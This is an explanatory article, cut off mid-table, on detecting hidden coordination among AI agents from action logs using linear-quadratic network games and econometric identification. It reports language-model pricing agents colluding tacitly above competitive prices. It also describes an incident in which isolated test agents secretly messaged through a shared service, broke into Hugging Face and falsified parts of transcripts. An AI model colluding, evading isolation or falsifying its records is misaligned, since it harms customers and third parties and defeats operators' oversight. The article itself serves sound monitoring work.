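# Detecting Hidden Coordination Among AI Agents from Their Actions: Linear-Quadratic Network Games as a Test

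## The game, the hidden network and the meaning of coordination

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that plans a step towards a goal, takes it, observes the result and repeats. Organisations run groups of these agents, which may set prices, place bids, order stock or request shared computing time. Hidden coordination occurs when some of the agents act jointly and the people responsible for them cannot see it. Economists use linear-quadratic network games to model groups of people or firms whose members affect one another's choices. Under certain conditions, they can infer the network of influence from the recorded choices. The same method might identify which AI agents in a deployment are coordinating.

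An operator checking for hidden coordination usually starts from a log of actions over thousands of rounds. The log might show that agent 7 requested 40 units of compute at noon and agent 12 requested 25, but it does not record which agent was responding to which. Reading the agents' messages helps only if messages exist and the operator has them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sorts deployments by who governs the agents: one organisation, several organisations whose agents share an environment under agreed rules, or no central authority, as on the open internet. In the last two settings, an operator may well see only a rival agent's prices, which is the main reason to use a test that needs only actions.

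### From payoffs to best responses

The model has n agents, and each agent i picks one number, its action a_i. The action could be a price, a quantity, a bid or an amount of compute. Leng, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadratic Games on Networks*, write the agent's payoff as

u_i = b_i a_i − ½a_i² + β a_i Σ_j G_ij a_j

The first term contains the marginal benefit b_i, the agent's own reason to act more or less, whatever the others do. An outside observer usually cannot see it. The second term is a penalty that grows faster than the action, so each extra unit adds a larger penalty than the one before. In the third term, G_ij is the weight of the tie through which agent j's action affects agent i (zero if there is no tie or if i and j are the same agent), while β sets the sign and overall strength of all the ties. Since β and G enter only as a product, behaviour depends on them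 only through the table βG, called the interaction matrix.

To find the best action for agent i, hold everyone else's action fixed and differentiate the payoff with respect to a_i. The result is b_i − a_i + β Σ_j G_ij a_j. Setting it to zero gives the best response:

a_i = b_i + β Σ_j G_ij a_j

The second derivative is −1, so this is a maximum. The agent starts from what it would do alone and adjusts by a weighted sum of what the others do.

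If βG_ij is positive, the two actions are complements, so an increase in j's action raises i's incentive to act, as when two agents work on parts of the same project. If βG_ij is negative, the actions are substitutes. The standard example is two agents selling into the same market, where extra supply from one lowers the price the other can get. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou (2006), in *Who's Who in Networks*, define both terms through the cross-derivative of the payoff, ∂²u_i/∂a_i∂a_j, which here equals βG_ij.

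Complements and substitutes describe incentives, not welfare. Jackson, Rogers and Zenou (2016), in *Networks*, give the examples of studying and crime. Both are complements among friends, but more studying benefits other people and more crime harms them. A term in u_i that depends only on the other agents' actions can make agent i better or worse off, but it vanishes when u_i is differentiated with respect to i's own action, so it does not change i's best response. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours (2014), in *Strategic Interaction and Networks*, list three games with the same best responses: one in which neighbours' contributions to a public good benefit the agent, one in which neighbours' actions hurt it, and one in which firms compete in quantities. An observer with a perfect record of actions could not tell the three apart, and so could not tell from actions alone who is harmed.

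### Equilibrium, and how influence travels

Writing all n best responses at once gives a = b + βGa, where a and b are now lists with one entry per agent. Rearranged, with I as the identity matrix,

a = (I − βG)⁻¹ b

These actions form a Nash equilibrium, meaning no agent gains by changing only its own action. Ballester, Calvó-Armengol and Zenou solved for this kind of equilibrium in networks of complements (with a uniform substitute effect across the whole group). They found that when agents differ only in their network position, each agent's action is proportional to a count of the paths leading out from it, with longer paths counting for less. Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours then analyzed substitutes, and mixtures of substitutes and complements, with interactions of any strength.

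Suppose two agents each have b = 1 and a substitute tie of −0.3 to the other. Alone, each would choose 1. With the tie, their actions must satisfy a_1 = 1 − 0.3a_2 and a_2 = 1 − 0.3a_1, so each chooses 1/1.3, or about 0.769. If the other agent stays at 0.769, an agent earns 0.2959 by staying there too, 0.2954 by moving up to 0.8 and 0.2935 by moving down to 0.7, so neither has a reason to move.

The inverse matrix hides a chain of reactions. When the ties are weak enough it equals a sum:

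(I − βG)⁻¹ = I + βG + (βG)² + (βG)³ + …

For the two agents, the sum is 1 − 0.3 + 0.09 − 0.027 + …, which converges to 0.769. Each agent lowers its action by 0.3 because of the other, then raises it by 0.09 because the other is holding back too, and so on. In a larger group, (βG)^k gives the effects that travel along paths of k steps. For example, consider three agents in a line, with ties of −0.3 between agents 1 and 2 and between agents 2 and 3, but no tie between agents 1 and 3. If agent 1's marginal benefit rises by 0.1, its action rises by about 0.111, agent 2's falls by 0.037, and agent 3's rises by 0.011, even though agent 1's action does not appear in agent 3's payoff.

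With substitutes, the sign of one agent's influence on another flips with each link between them, so activity levels are a poor guide to position in the network. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, compare two lines of five otherwise identical agents. With complements of strength 0.3, the middle agent acts most. With substitutes of the same strength, the two end agents act most (about 0.84 when b = 1), followed by the middle agent (0.67) and then the end agents' neighbours (0.55).

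### When the reactions die out

All this requires the chain of reactions to die out. The usual condition is that the spectral radius of βG, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below one. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix scales a particular pattern of actions, so a spectral radius below one means that no pattern can keep growing from one round to the next. *Economic Networks* (Stachurski and Sargent, 2022) presents the underlying result, the Neumann series lemma, as the matrix version of the school formula 1 + x + x² + … = 1/(1 − x) for x between −1 and 1.

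With ties of −0.3, the two agents have eigenvalues of 0.3 and −0.3, well inside the limit. With ties of −1.2, the formula still returns an answer, 0.455 each, but agents adjusting to each other would not stay there. If one drifts slightly upward, the other's best response is to cut back by 1.2 times as much, which pushes the first up further. If actions cannot go below zero, one agent ends at 1 and the other at 0, depending on where they started. With complements of 1.2, each agent's increase leads the other to increase its own, without limit, and the formula returns a meaningless −5.

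The spectral-radius condition can be stricter than a single, stable equilibrium requires. Bramoullé and colleagues compare two networks of six agents, in which each agent has three substitute ties of equal strength. In the first network, the agents form two groups with ties only between the groups, so a change in one group's actions causes a change in the other's, which then affects the first. The equilibrium in which everyone acts loses its stability once tie strength reaches one third. In the second network, some of an agent's neighbours are also neighbours of each other and share the adjustment, so the equilibrium remains stable until tie strength reaches one half. The spectral radius reaches one at a tie strength of one third in both networks. A deployment that fails the condition may therefore still have a single, stable equilibrium, though the series of indirect effects no longer converges.

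### The inverse problem

So far we have derived the actions from a known network, but an operator sees the actions and wants to infer the network. In Leng and colleagues' version of this problem, the same agents play many games over one fixed network, their marginal benefits change from game to game, and an observer records only the actions. We call each such game, market or task an instance. The aim is to find the network G and the marginal benefits that together best explain the actions across all instances.

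Collecting more data does not by itself make this solvable. Twenty agents have 380 possible one-way ties, and each instance supplies twenty new observed actions but also adds twenty unknown marginal benefits. In the first version of their method, Leng and colleagues assume that these benefits are independent random draws. The correlations between actions then carry information about the ties, though not in an obvious way. In the three-agent line above, independent and equally variable marginal benefits produce a correlation of about −0.57 between agents 1 and 2, and of about +0.27 between agents 1 and 3. An operator who drew a tie wherever two agents' actions moved together would connect agents 1 and 3, the only pair without a tie. Members of a group may also merely resemble one another, a long-standing difficulty that econometricians call the reflection problem. Leng and colleagues tried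 their method on simulated games, Indian households, trading countries and Swiss cantons, so their results are not evidence about AI agents.

### What a recovered network would mean

If the recovery works, the operator has a table of which agents respond to which, but still has to decide what the table represents. Five different things are often confused here: correlated actions, payoff interdependence, communication, coordination and collusion.

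Correlation is the weakest sense of coordination. Two agents built on the same language model may both cut their bids on the morning of a software update without either affecting the other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that correlated decisions require some transfer of information, which can come from a common cause as well as from explicit communication, and that correlation is necessary but not sufficient for agents to work together. In the model, correlation can result from βG or from marginal benefits that move together.

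The model contains payoff interdependence, meaning that agent i's payoff depends directly on agent j's action in a way that changes i's incentives. βG_ij measures how much. Bramoullé and Kranton use "interdependence" more broadly, for any pair in which a small change in one agent's own reasons to act would shift the other's action. The corresponding entry of (I − βG)⁻¹ measures this broader interdependence and includes indirect paths, so agents 1 and 3 in the line are interdependent only in the broader sense. Neither sense implies anything improper. For example, two honest agents that draw on the same pool of compute are interdependent because the pool is finite.

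The equations don't include messages between agents. Agents can reach the equilibrium just by adjusting to prices or queue lengths, and they can exchange thousands of messages that don't change their actions. A recovered tie is therefore not evidence that the agents exchanged messages.

Agents coordinate when they choose their actions jointly or by a shared plan, whether or not this is forbidden. An operator who tells five agents to divide a job, for example, is asking them to coordinate. The basic game has no coordination, because each agent maximises its own payoff while taking the others' actions as given. When the equilibrium is unique, the agents also don't need to agree on which one to play.

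Collusion is a narrower term for unpermitted coordination that serves the participating agents' joint goal at the expense of the operator or of others. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) illustrates the importance of that expense with a simulation in which language-model agents run vending businesses at a shared location. Agents that buy stock together count as cooperating, because they are tiny customers of suppliers that serve thousands of others. They count as colluding when they align their retail prices, because they are the only vendors there and their customers lose the benefit of competition. The agents may be equally organised in both cases, so the distinction depends on who bears the harm.

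Other definitions are stricter. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) reviews a common one that requires a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at someone else's expense. Secrecy and intention are awkward requirements for software. Reid and colleagues use words such as "colluding" only to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without any claim about intent. This usage is more workable for anyone who has only a log, and it also covers tacit collusion, in which the parties watch and match each other's moves without communicating directly. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) cites simulations in which independent learning programs came to charge prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages or being instructed to collude.

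Tacit collusion among humans is often lawful. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) argues that the law tolerates it on the assumption that it is difficult, unstable and error-prone, and that this assumption does not hold for AI agents. Critics reply that the experiments are stylised and may overstate how long collusion would last in markets with many firms or fast-changing conditions. The definition used here depends on whether the operator, or whoever sets the rules of the deployment, permitted the conduct, regardless of whether it is legal.

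The game as it stands cannot represent collusion. It does not model what the operator permits, its players do not include the customers who would pay the higher price, and no agent values another's payoff. The last omission is the easiest to repair. If each of the two agents in the example also valued the other's payoff, both would settle below 0.769, and a log of their actions could record the change.

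## Deciding whether a deployment of AI agents fits the model

A log of actions is useful for this purpose only if the agents behave roughly like the players in the game. Some markets come close. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, base their theory on two sellers with linear demand. Seller i sells D − s·p_i + r·p_j units, where p_i is its own price, p_j is its rival's, s measures how many customers its own price drives away and r measures how many the rival's price sends to it. If each unit costs the seller c_i, its profit in a single round is highest at

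p_i = (D + s·c_i)/(2s) + (r/2s)·p_j

This is the best response of the linear-quadratic game. The price is the action, (D + s·c_i)/(2s) is the marginal benefit, and r/(2s) is the tie. Keppo and colleagues assume that s is larger than r, so the tie is below one half and the chain of reactions dies out.

### Five checks before estimation

First, the action must be a number the agent can move freely up or down. A log is unsuitable if it consists mostly of text and tool calls, or if many of its numbers are at zero or at a cap. An agent at its cap does not react to small changes in other agents' actions, even when it has strong ties to them. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), language-model agents that chose quantities for several products divided the market among themselves. If an agent abandons a product completely, its column for that product contains only zeros, which makes its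 response impossible to estimate.

The same agents also have to appear in many instances. The operator needs the version history as well as the list of agents, because it is easy to miss that "agent 7" received a new language model or a new prompt in March. Consecutive rounds are not separate instances if the agents remember earlier ones. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), each agent could read the previous 100 rounds, so a 300-round run contains far fewer than 300 independent observations.

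The model also requires a stable network. One rough check is to split the log in half and compare how each pair of agents moves together in the two halves. If the pattern changes and the agents' inputs do not, the ties have probably changed. In *Gradient Dynamics in Linear Quadratic Network Games with Time-Varying Connectivity and Population Fluctuation*, Al Taha, Rokade and Parise (2023) studied a network redrawn at random every round. They proved that agents who keep adjusting in the profitable direction, by smaller and smaller steps, converge to the equilibrium of the average network. A tie present in a random fifth of rounds therefore has the same effect on settled play as a permanent tie one fifth as strong, so an operator could mistake a strong, occasional alliance for a weak, permanent one.

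The operator also needs an agent-specific input for each agent, which is an observed variable that changes that agent's incentives and no other agent's. In the linear market this is the unit cost, since a rise of 1 in c_i raises seller i's own best price by 0.5 and affects the rival's price only through the tie. A deployment fails this check if the input is missing from the log, never changes, or changes for every agent at once. The main pricing experiments described below would fail because the sellers' costs are equal and fixed within each run. A one-shot equilibrium (the equilibrium of a single round played in isolation) would then give the same prices in every round, and any variation in the logged prices would come from experimenting and from reactions to earlier rounds.

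Finally, the agents' actions should have settled near best responses. An operator who knows the payoffs can calculate each agent's best response to the others' recorded actions and compare it with what the agent did. Without the payoffs, the operator can look for signs that play has not settled, such as trends, cycles and past actions that predict present ones. The operator can't assume that agents will settle, because *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) reports that no comprehensive theory explains when learning agents converge to an equilibrium, cycle or behave chaotically. Steady prices don't show that sellers are near best responses either. Keppo and colleagues count a market as converged once the sellers' prices stay within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, which two sellers can do at any price level.

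### Agents need not know the network

In the linear-quadratic game, agents can play an equilibrium of a network they have never seen, because each agent's own payoff contains all the information it needs. *Learning and Selfconfirming Equilibria in Network Games* (Battigalli, Panebianco and Pin, 2018) studies agents who observe only their own payoff u and know their own action a and marginal benefit b. Such an agent can work out the total influence of the others as u/a − b + a/2, then best-respond to that total in the next round.

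Suppose the earlier pair of agents, with b = 1 and a substitute tie of −0.3, both start at 1. Each earns 1 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and infers an influence of 0.2 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.3. Over the next three rounds, each plays 0.7, 0.79 and 0.763, and after a few more rounds both reach the Nash equilibrium of 0.769. Neither has learned that the other exists. Battigalli and colleagues show that the process returns to equilibrium after small disturbances if the spectral radius of the ties among the active agents is below one.

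The exception is an agent that chooses zero. Its payoff is zero whatever the others do, so it learns nothing and may stay at zero even when acting would give it a higher payoff. In one four-agent example with positive ties of 0.2, Battigalli and colleagues find a single Nash equilibrium but sixteen resting points, one for each set of agents that might be active. A long run of zeros in a log therefore does not show that an agent has no ties, because the agent may have stopped experimenting.

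### How language models play

These theorems are about agents that follow a stated rule. Whether language models follow such a rule is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the game, the opponent and the prompt.

In games where each player picks from a short list of options, language models do much better when the game is familiar. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports perfect accuracy on textbook games and a sharp drop on newly generated ones. Success was 7% in games with twelve options per player, against 83% in three-option games padded with text to the same length, so prompt length does not explain the gap. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) compared four language models and found that the three larger ones tended to cooperate instead of playing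 the equilibrium when they answered directly. Step-by-step reasoning brought one of them, Llama-70B, almost exactly to equilibrium, but the other two varied from run to run.

The pricing experiments are closer to what an operator would face. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents set prices against each other for 300 rounds. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, but not the demand function. They were told to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. With unit costs of 1, the one-shot Nash price was 1.47, and a monopolist owning both firms would have charged 1.92. Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets with each of two prompts. Agents told that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume charged an average of 1.69 over the last 50 rounds. Agents whose prompt instead repeated the importance of profit charged more, sometimes above 1.92, and earned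 close to the maximum monopoly profit.

The problem persists in newer models. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit-focused prompt, and found an average price of 1.79 and a median of 1.72. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested nine language models in markets with two and three sellers. The model whose stated reasoning best matched the structure of its decisions still priced above Nash in both market sizes, so an honest-looking explanation does not rule out collusive prices.

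Keppo and colleagues give the clearest evidence on when the one-shot equilibrium holds. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in the same two-seller market, with ten runs per condition and up to 1,000 rounds per run. Two impatient agents, instructed to care only about immediate profit, settled at the Nash price of 1.47. Two patient agents settled at 1.80, and a patient agent paired with an impatient one settled at 1.62. When only one of two patient agents could see its rival's past prices, the average was 1.58. The result for two impatient agents agrees with the theory in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026). In that theory, agents that predict the others' next action and best-respond to it end up near the one-shot equilibrium, and cannot be expected to reach equilibria that rest on future rewards and punishments.

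However, prompting does not reliably make agents impatient. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit, and the average price barely moved, from 1.689 to 1.685. This doesn't contradict the result from Keppo and colleagues, who used a stronger instruction and a different language model. Given both results, an operator should check the agents' prices rather than trust the prompt.

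An operator should also recalculate the equilibrium used as the benchmark whenever the number of agents changes. Keppo and colleagues report prices 36% above the competitive level with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, and conclude that more sellers break up collusion. But they measure all three against 1.47, the Nash price for two sellers. With their stated demand function and parameters, the Nash price falls to about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five, which puts the reported prices roughly 46%, 23% and 15% above it. Collusion still weakens after three sellers, but the five-seller markets, which never met the convergence rule, were not close to competitive.

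Quantity games produce a similar pattern. Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), in *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, let GPT-4 choose how much to produce and how much to invest. GPT-4 converged to Nash in all three runs against an opponent fixed at the Nash quantity and in all three runs against a program that always best-responded to the previous round. In nine runs against another copy of GPT-4, output often fell to as little as half the Nash level, and average prices ranged from 110% to more than 180% of the Nash price.

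Deshpande and Jacobson argue that the low output was deliberate. They calculated that two best-responding players would have returned to within 1% of Nash in about three rounds from every recorded state. This shows that equilibrium was close, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 knew how to reach it. The runs against fixed and best-responding opponents are better evidence, since they show that GPT-4 could find the equilibrium when the other side did not restrict output. With five firms of different sizes, the four largest produced less than their Nash quantities while the smallest produced more. Replacing the two largest with best-responding programs returned the price almost to its Nash level.

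In all of these market experiments, every seller competes with every other, so the results provide little evidence about whether language models would settle at the equilibrium of a sparse network, where each agent has only a few ties.

### When agents remember earlier rounds

Agents that price above the one-shot equilibrium usually remember earlier rounds and respond to them. An agent may keep its price high because it expects a price war if it cuts, and it may cut because its rival did so last week. Sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes this way, according to the folk theorem, a standard result on repeated games that Bichler and colleagues summarise. The one-shot game has no earlier rounds, so fitting it to such data distorts the estimated ties between agents.

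Fish and colleagues measured the memory by regressing each price on the same seller's previous price and the rival's previous price. With the profit-focused prompt, the coefficients were 0.484 and 0.103. If two sellers followed this rule with independent random disturbances, neither would react to the other's current price, but their same-round prices would have a correlation of about 0.13 because both depend on earlier prices. An analyst who fitted the one-shot game, assuming independent marginal benefits, would get a tie of about 0.07. The true long-run response to a lasting change in the rival's price is 0.103/(1 − 0.484), or about 0.20.

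Fish and colleagues consider the positive response to the rival's price consistent with rewards and punishments. Best-responding would also produce it, because prices are strategic complements. Near the Nash price in their market, a seller that cared only about the current round would raise its price by about 0.04 for every 0.10 the rival added. The coefficient alone cannot separate the two explanations, but forcing one agent to deviate and observing how the other responds might.

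Successful collusion also leaves little price variation to analyze. In one of Keppo and colleagues' runs with patient agents, the two prices settled at about 1.79, with standard deviations of 0.011 and 0.005. An analyst could fit those prices with the one-shot game by giving both sellers a higher marginal benefit, which nobody observes, and that term would absorb the extra markup.

An operator can test for memory by checking whether yesterday's actions help predict today's after controlling for today's inputs. The operator can also read the agents' configuration to see whether past rounds or saved plans go into the prompt. If memory matters, the analyst can add past actions to the equations, or treat each long stretch between cost changes as one instance and use its average price. The second option loses most of the sample.

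### Three deployments compared

| Check | Pricing agents | Agents requesting shared compute | Task agents meant to work separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical action | Price | Units requested, often zero or at a quota | Mostly text, code and tool calls |
| Same agents, many instances | Usually | Partly; agents leave when their jobs end | Rarely; agents run in temporary batches |
| Stable network | While products and customers stay similar | Ties change with the load | Roles can change within hours |
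| Agent-specific inputs | Unit costs | Size of each agent's job | Assigned tasks, with no clear numerical effect |
| Play near best responses | If agents are short-sighted, or after allowing for memory | Plausible if agents learn from their own waiting times | No fixed payoff to respond to |

Pricing agents fit the model well if the operator has cost data and deals with the agents' memory. Even then the fit isn't exact, because the demand function used in the experiments gives curved best responses, which a straight line approximates accurately only over a modest range of prices.

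Agents that request shared compute fit the model only in part. Their requests are numbers and their job sizes make good inputs, but the ties between agents depend on how full the pool is. If five agents share 100 units and each asks for 10, they all get what they want and have no reason to care about one another. If each asks for 30, they want 150 units in total, and every extra unit one agent gets comes out of another's share. An analyst who combined data from quiet and busy periods would recover an average of two different networks. It would be better to analyse the busy hours separately and to exclude agents at their quotas. Even then, every agent would have a legitimate substitute tie to every other, and the operator would look for pairs that differ from that pattern.

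### Agents that were supposed to work alone

Task agents fit the model worst, and a serious recent case of hidden coordination involved agents of this kind. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes internal tests of its models' hacking abilities in July 2026. OpenAI ran the agents on isolated virtual computers and intended them to work independently. Some agents that were stuck on their tasks discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared service for installing software. They pooled their findings, divided up the work and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

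The evaluation organisation METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), classes the episode as unsanctioned coordination. It also meets the definition of collusion used here, because the agents pursued a shared aim, cheating the tests, at the expense of OpenAI and Hugging Face.

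An analyst could have turned the agents' behaviour into numbers, for example by counting each agent's requests to the shared service every hour. Agents working on separate tasks should have no ties, so any genuine tie would have been a warning, and the analyst would not have had to subtract the effects of legitimate competition first. There was also a sign of trouble in the numbers on 4 July, before the attack on Hugging Face, when sustained heavy activity by agents knocked the service out.

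Recovering the network from such counts would have been much harder. OpenAI launched the agents in several batches, so their activity would have risen together even without contact, and a shared base model could have made their activity even more alike. The relationships also kept changing. At one point an agent asked the others to hold off while it prepared the next step, and they waited. In the counts, one agent would have been active while the rest were idle, whereas at other times they were all busy together. METR found that a single coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments during its active periods, and that 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. The agents did influence one another, but how an agent reacted depended on what a message told it to do, which a fixed table of ties can't represent.

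Ordinary logs were far more informative. A record of which agent wrote an entry in the shared service, and which agents then read it, would show contact directly, and the messages show what the contact was for. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but that system was not running on these tests. OpenAI made the estimate by looking back at a known incident, so the system could perform worse on an unfamiliar one. An OpenAI team had seen agents using the message board in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand how significant it was.

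Text logs also have weaknesses. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and the investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Activity counts are easy to collect, and they would be harder for agents to falsify if the operator recorded them on a system the agents couldn't access. An unexplained jump in those counts would have been a good reason to start reading the messages.

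## Checking whether the network can be recovered at all

Even if a deployment passes all five checks, the operator may be unable to recover the network. If two different networks would produce exactly the same data, collecting more data will not show which one is real. Economists call this a failure of identification. They look for it before estimating anything, because estimation software will usually return a network even when identification fails.

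The formulas below use the notation of econometrics, in which W is the network and ρ is the strength of its ties, so the interaction matrix βG becomes ρW. The symbol β now means the effect of an agent's own input on its action.

### The reflection problem

*Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1993) described the best-known failure, the reflection problem. It arises when a researcher sees that members of a group behave alike and wants to know whether the group's average behaviour influences its members. Manski later compared this to watching a person and their mirror image move together. However long you watch, you can't tell which one causes the other to move unless you already know something about mirrors.

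Members of a group may behave alike for several reasons. An endogenous effect is a response to what the others do, as when a pricing agent raises its price because its rivals raised theirs. A contextual effect is a response to the others' characteristics or circumstances, as when the agent raises its price because it sees that its rivals' costs have gone up, whatever they charge. A correlated effect involves no response to the others. For example, agents may raise their prices together because they run on the same language model or because of a common shock. Only endogenous effects belong in the interaction matrix, and only they set off a chain of reactions.

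Leave correlated effects aside for now. In the linear-in-means model, each agent responds to the group's average action ā and average input x̄:

a_i = α + ρā + βx_i + γx̄ + ε_i

Here α is a constant, ρ is the endogenous effect, γ is the contextual effect and ε_i covers everything unobserved. In a large group the ε terms average out, so taking the mean of both sides gives ā = α + ρā + (β + γ)x̄, and therefore

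ā = α/(1 − ρ) + [(β + γ)/(1 − ρ)] x̄

The average action is an exact function of the average input, so it carries no information of its own. Substituting it back into the first equation gives

a_i = α/(1 − ρ) + βx_i + [(γ + ρβ)/(1 − ρ)] x̄ + ε_i

Regressing agents' actions on their own inputs and the average inputs identifies β and the composite (γ + ρβ)/(1 − ρ), but not ρ and γ separately. For example, if β and the composite both equal 1, two explanations fit the data equally well. Either ρ = 0.5 and γ = 0, so the agents respond to one another's actions, or ρ = 0 and γ = 1, so they ignore one another's actions and respond only to inputs.

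This calculation assumes that the researcher knows who belongs to which group. Manski (1991), the working-paper version, showed that the problem is worse without that knowledge. Suppose a researcher has data on students' ability, ethnicity and achievement. If she assumes that students form groups by both ability and ethnicity, the data will always fit the claim that each student's achievement mirrors the group's. If she assumes that they form groups by ethnicity alone, the data will fit the claim that groups have no influence. An analyst who guessed which agents form a group from their model versions and prompts could likewise mistake a result of that guess for evidence about influence.

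An operator with a log can get a better answer than Manski's researcher, who sees each person only once, because the operator sees the same agents many times, with inputs that change from one instance to the next.

### When the network is known

*Identification of peer effects through social networks* (Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin, 2009) showed that the reflection problem can usually be solved if the network is known and isn't made up of closed groups of equal size. In a one-way chain, for example, agent 1 responds to agent 2 and agent 2 responds to agent 3, but agent 1 has no tie to agent 3. When agent 3's input rises by one unit, agent 3's action rises by β, agent 2's by ρβ + γ and agent 1's by ρ(ρβ + γ). Agent 3's input can reach agent 1 only through agent 2's action, so dividing agent 1's change by agent 2's gives ρ. If ρ = 0.3, γ = 0.5 and β = 0.4, agent 1's action rises by 0.186 and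 agent 2's by 0.62, and the ratio is 0.3.

The general condition is that the matrices I, W and W² are linearly independent, meaning that no weighted sum of two of them equals the third. W contains each agent's direct ties, and W² contains two-step paths to friends of friends. An analyst can check this by stacking each matrix into one long column and confirming that the three columns have rank three. The theorem also requires that ρβ + γ is not zero, since otherwise the network has no visible effect.

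Closed groups of equal size fail the condition. In groups of three, W² = ½I + ½W, because the friends of an agent's friends are only the agent and its existing friends. Two groups of different sizes satisfy the condition, because an agent's influence on itself through the others is weaker in a larger group. Even when the condition holds, Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin expect estimates to be imprecise if nearly everyone is linked to everyone else.

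The requirement is weaker if there are no contextual effects. For a single known network, *Estimating peer effects in noisy, low-rank networks via network smoothing* (2026) then requires only that the average characteristics of agents' neighbours add information beyond the agents' own characteristics.

The log also has to record the action that agents respond to. *Identifying Peer Effects in Networks with Unobserved Effort and Isolated Students* (Houndetoungan, Kouame and Vlassopoulos, 2026) studies American students who respond to their friends' effort, using data that contain only grades. Treating grades as effort gave a peer effect of 0.507, while a model that separated the two gave 0.856. The difference arises because some students have no friends in the data, and school-wide shocks affect them differently from other students. An operator who logs agents' revenue instead of the prices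 they choose risks a similar error.

Even a perfectly recovered network would not explain why agents respond as they do. Bramoullé, Djebbari and Fortin conclude in *Peer Effects in Networks* that network data generally solve the reflection problem but generally do not identify the preferences behind the responses.

The argument requires knowing W, and an operator searching for hidden coordination doesn't know it. With a known W, two sets of parameters that have the same reduced form must satisfy an equation in I, W and W², and the linear independence of these matrices implies that the two sets are equal. But when W is unknown, an alternative explanation can involve a different network, W\*. The equation then contains I, W, W\* and W\*W, so the independence of I, W and W² is no longer enough to rule out the alternative.

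### Recovering an unknown network from inputs

De Paula, Rasul and Souza (2025), in *Identifying Network Ties from Panel Data*, found conditions under which a researcher can recover the whole network without any data on ties. Their model for agent i in instance t is

a_it = ρ Σ_j W_ij a_jt + βx_it + γ Σ_j W_ij x_jt + ε_it

Solving for all the actions at once gives the reduced form

Π = (I − ρW)⁻¹(βI + γW)

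The entry Π_ij is the total effect, direct and indirect, of agent j's input on agent i's action. An analyst can estimate it by regressing agent i's action on all the agents' inputs.

With N agents, Π has N² coefficients, each giving one equation. The unknowns are the N(N − 1) possible ties plus ρ, β and γ, so ten agents give 100 equations for 93 unknowns. The surplus is N − 3, or N − 2 once assumption A4 below removes one unknown. Even under A4, equations outnumber unknowns only with three or more agents, not with as few as two, as De Paula and colleagues write.

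A surplus of equations doesn't guarantee a single solution, so the theorems rest on six assumptions.

| Assumption | In plain words | What could break it among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | No agent's action enters its own best response | The analyst treats a team of interacting agents as one agent |
| A2 | Reactions die out: \|ρ\| is below one, and the absolute strengths of each agent's responses add up to less than one | Large fleets: with 100 agents, responses of 0.02 to everyone else already add up to 1.98 |
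| A3 | Responses to others' actions and to their inputs do not cancel out (ρβ + γ ≠ 0) | Sellers that maximise joint profit |
| A4 | The weights in at least one row of W sum to one | The agent chosen for this row has no ties |
| A5 | The diagonal of W² is not constant, so at least two agents differ in the total strength of their two-way ties | Identical agents with identical ties, or ties that all run one way |
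| A6 | The same agents and the same network appear in every instance | Version updates and temporary batches |

A4 only sets the scale of W. Doubling every entry of W while halving ρ and γ would change nothing observable, so the analyst has to fix the size of one row. The set-up also requires that the inputs be unrelated to the unobserved influences in ε, and that no agent's input be a fixed combination of the other agents' inputs. The same W must govern responses to both actions and inputs, which de Paula and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

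The proof first shows that no small change in the parameters leaves Π unchanged. It then shows that only finitely many sets of parameters can produce the same Π, at most one with ρβ + γ positive and at most one with it negative. An operator who knew Π exactly would therefore have at most two candidates.

De Paula and colleagues describe a special case in which the second candidate has the signs of ρ, γ and every entry of W reversed. That ambiguity is harmless here because ρW is the same for both candidates.

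Extra conditions reduce the two candidates to one. One sufficient condition is that ρ is positive and W has no negative entries, so all ties are complements. If all ties have the same sign but may be substitutes, one candidate remains when every agent can reach every other along the ties, and either W has at least two real eigenvalues or |ρ| is below about 0.71. Neither result covers a mixture of complements and substitutes, which an operator might face if all agents compete for a pool of compute while a few secretly support one another.

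### A worked example with three agents

De Paula and colleagues illustrate the method with three agents. Suppose that the analyst has found

| Effect on the action of | Agent 1's input | Agent 2's input | Agent 3's input |
|---|---|---|---|
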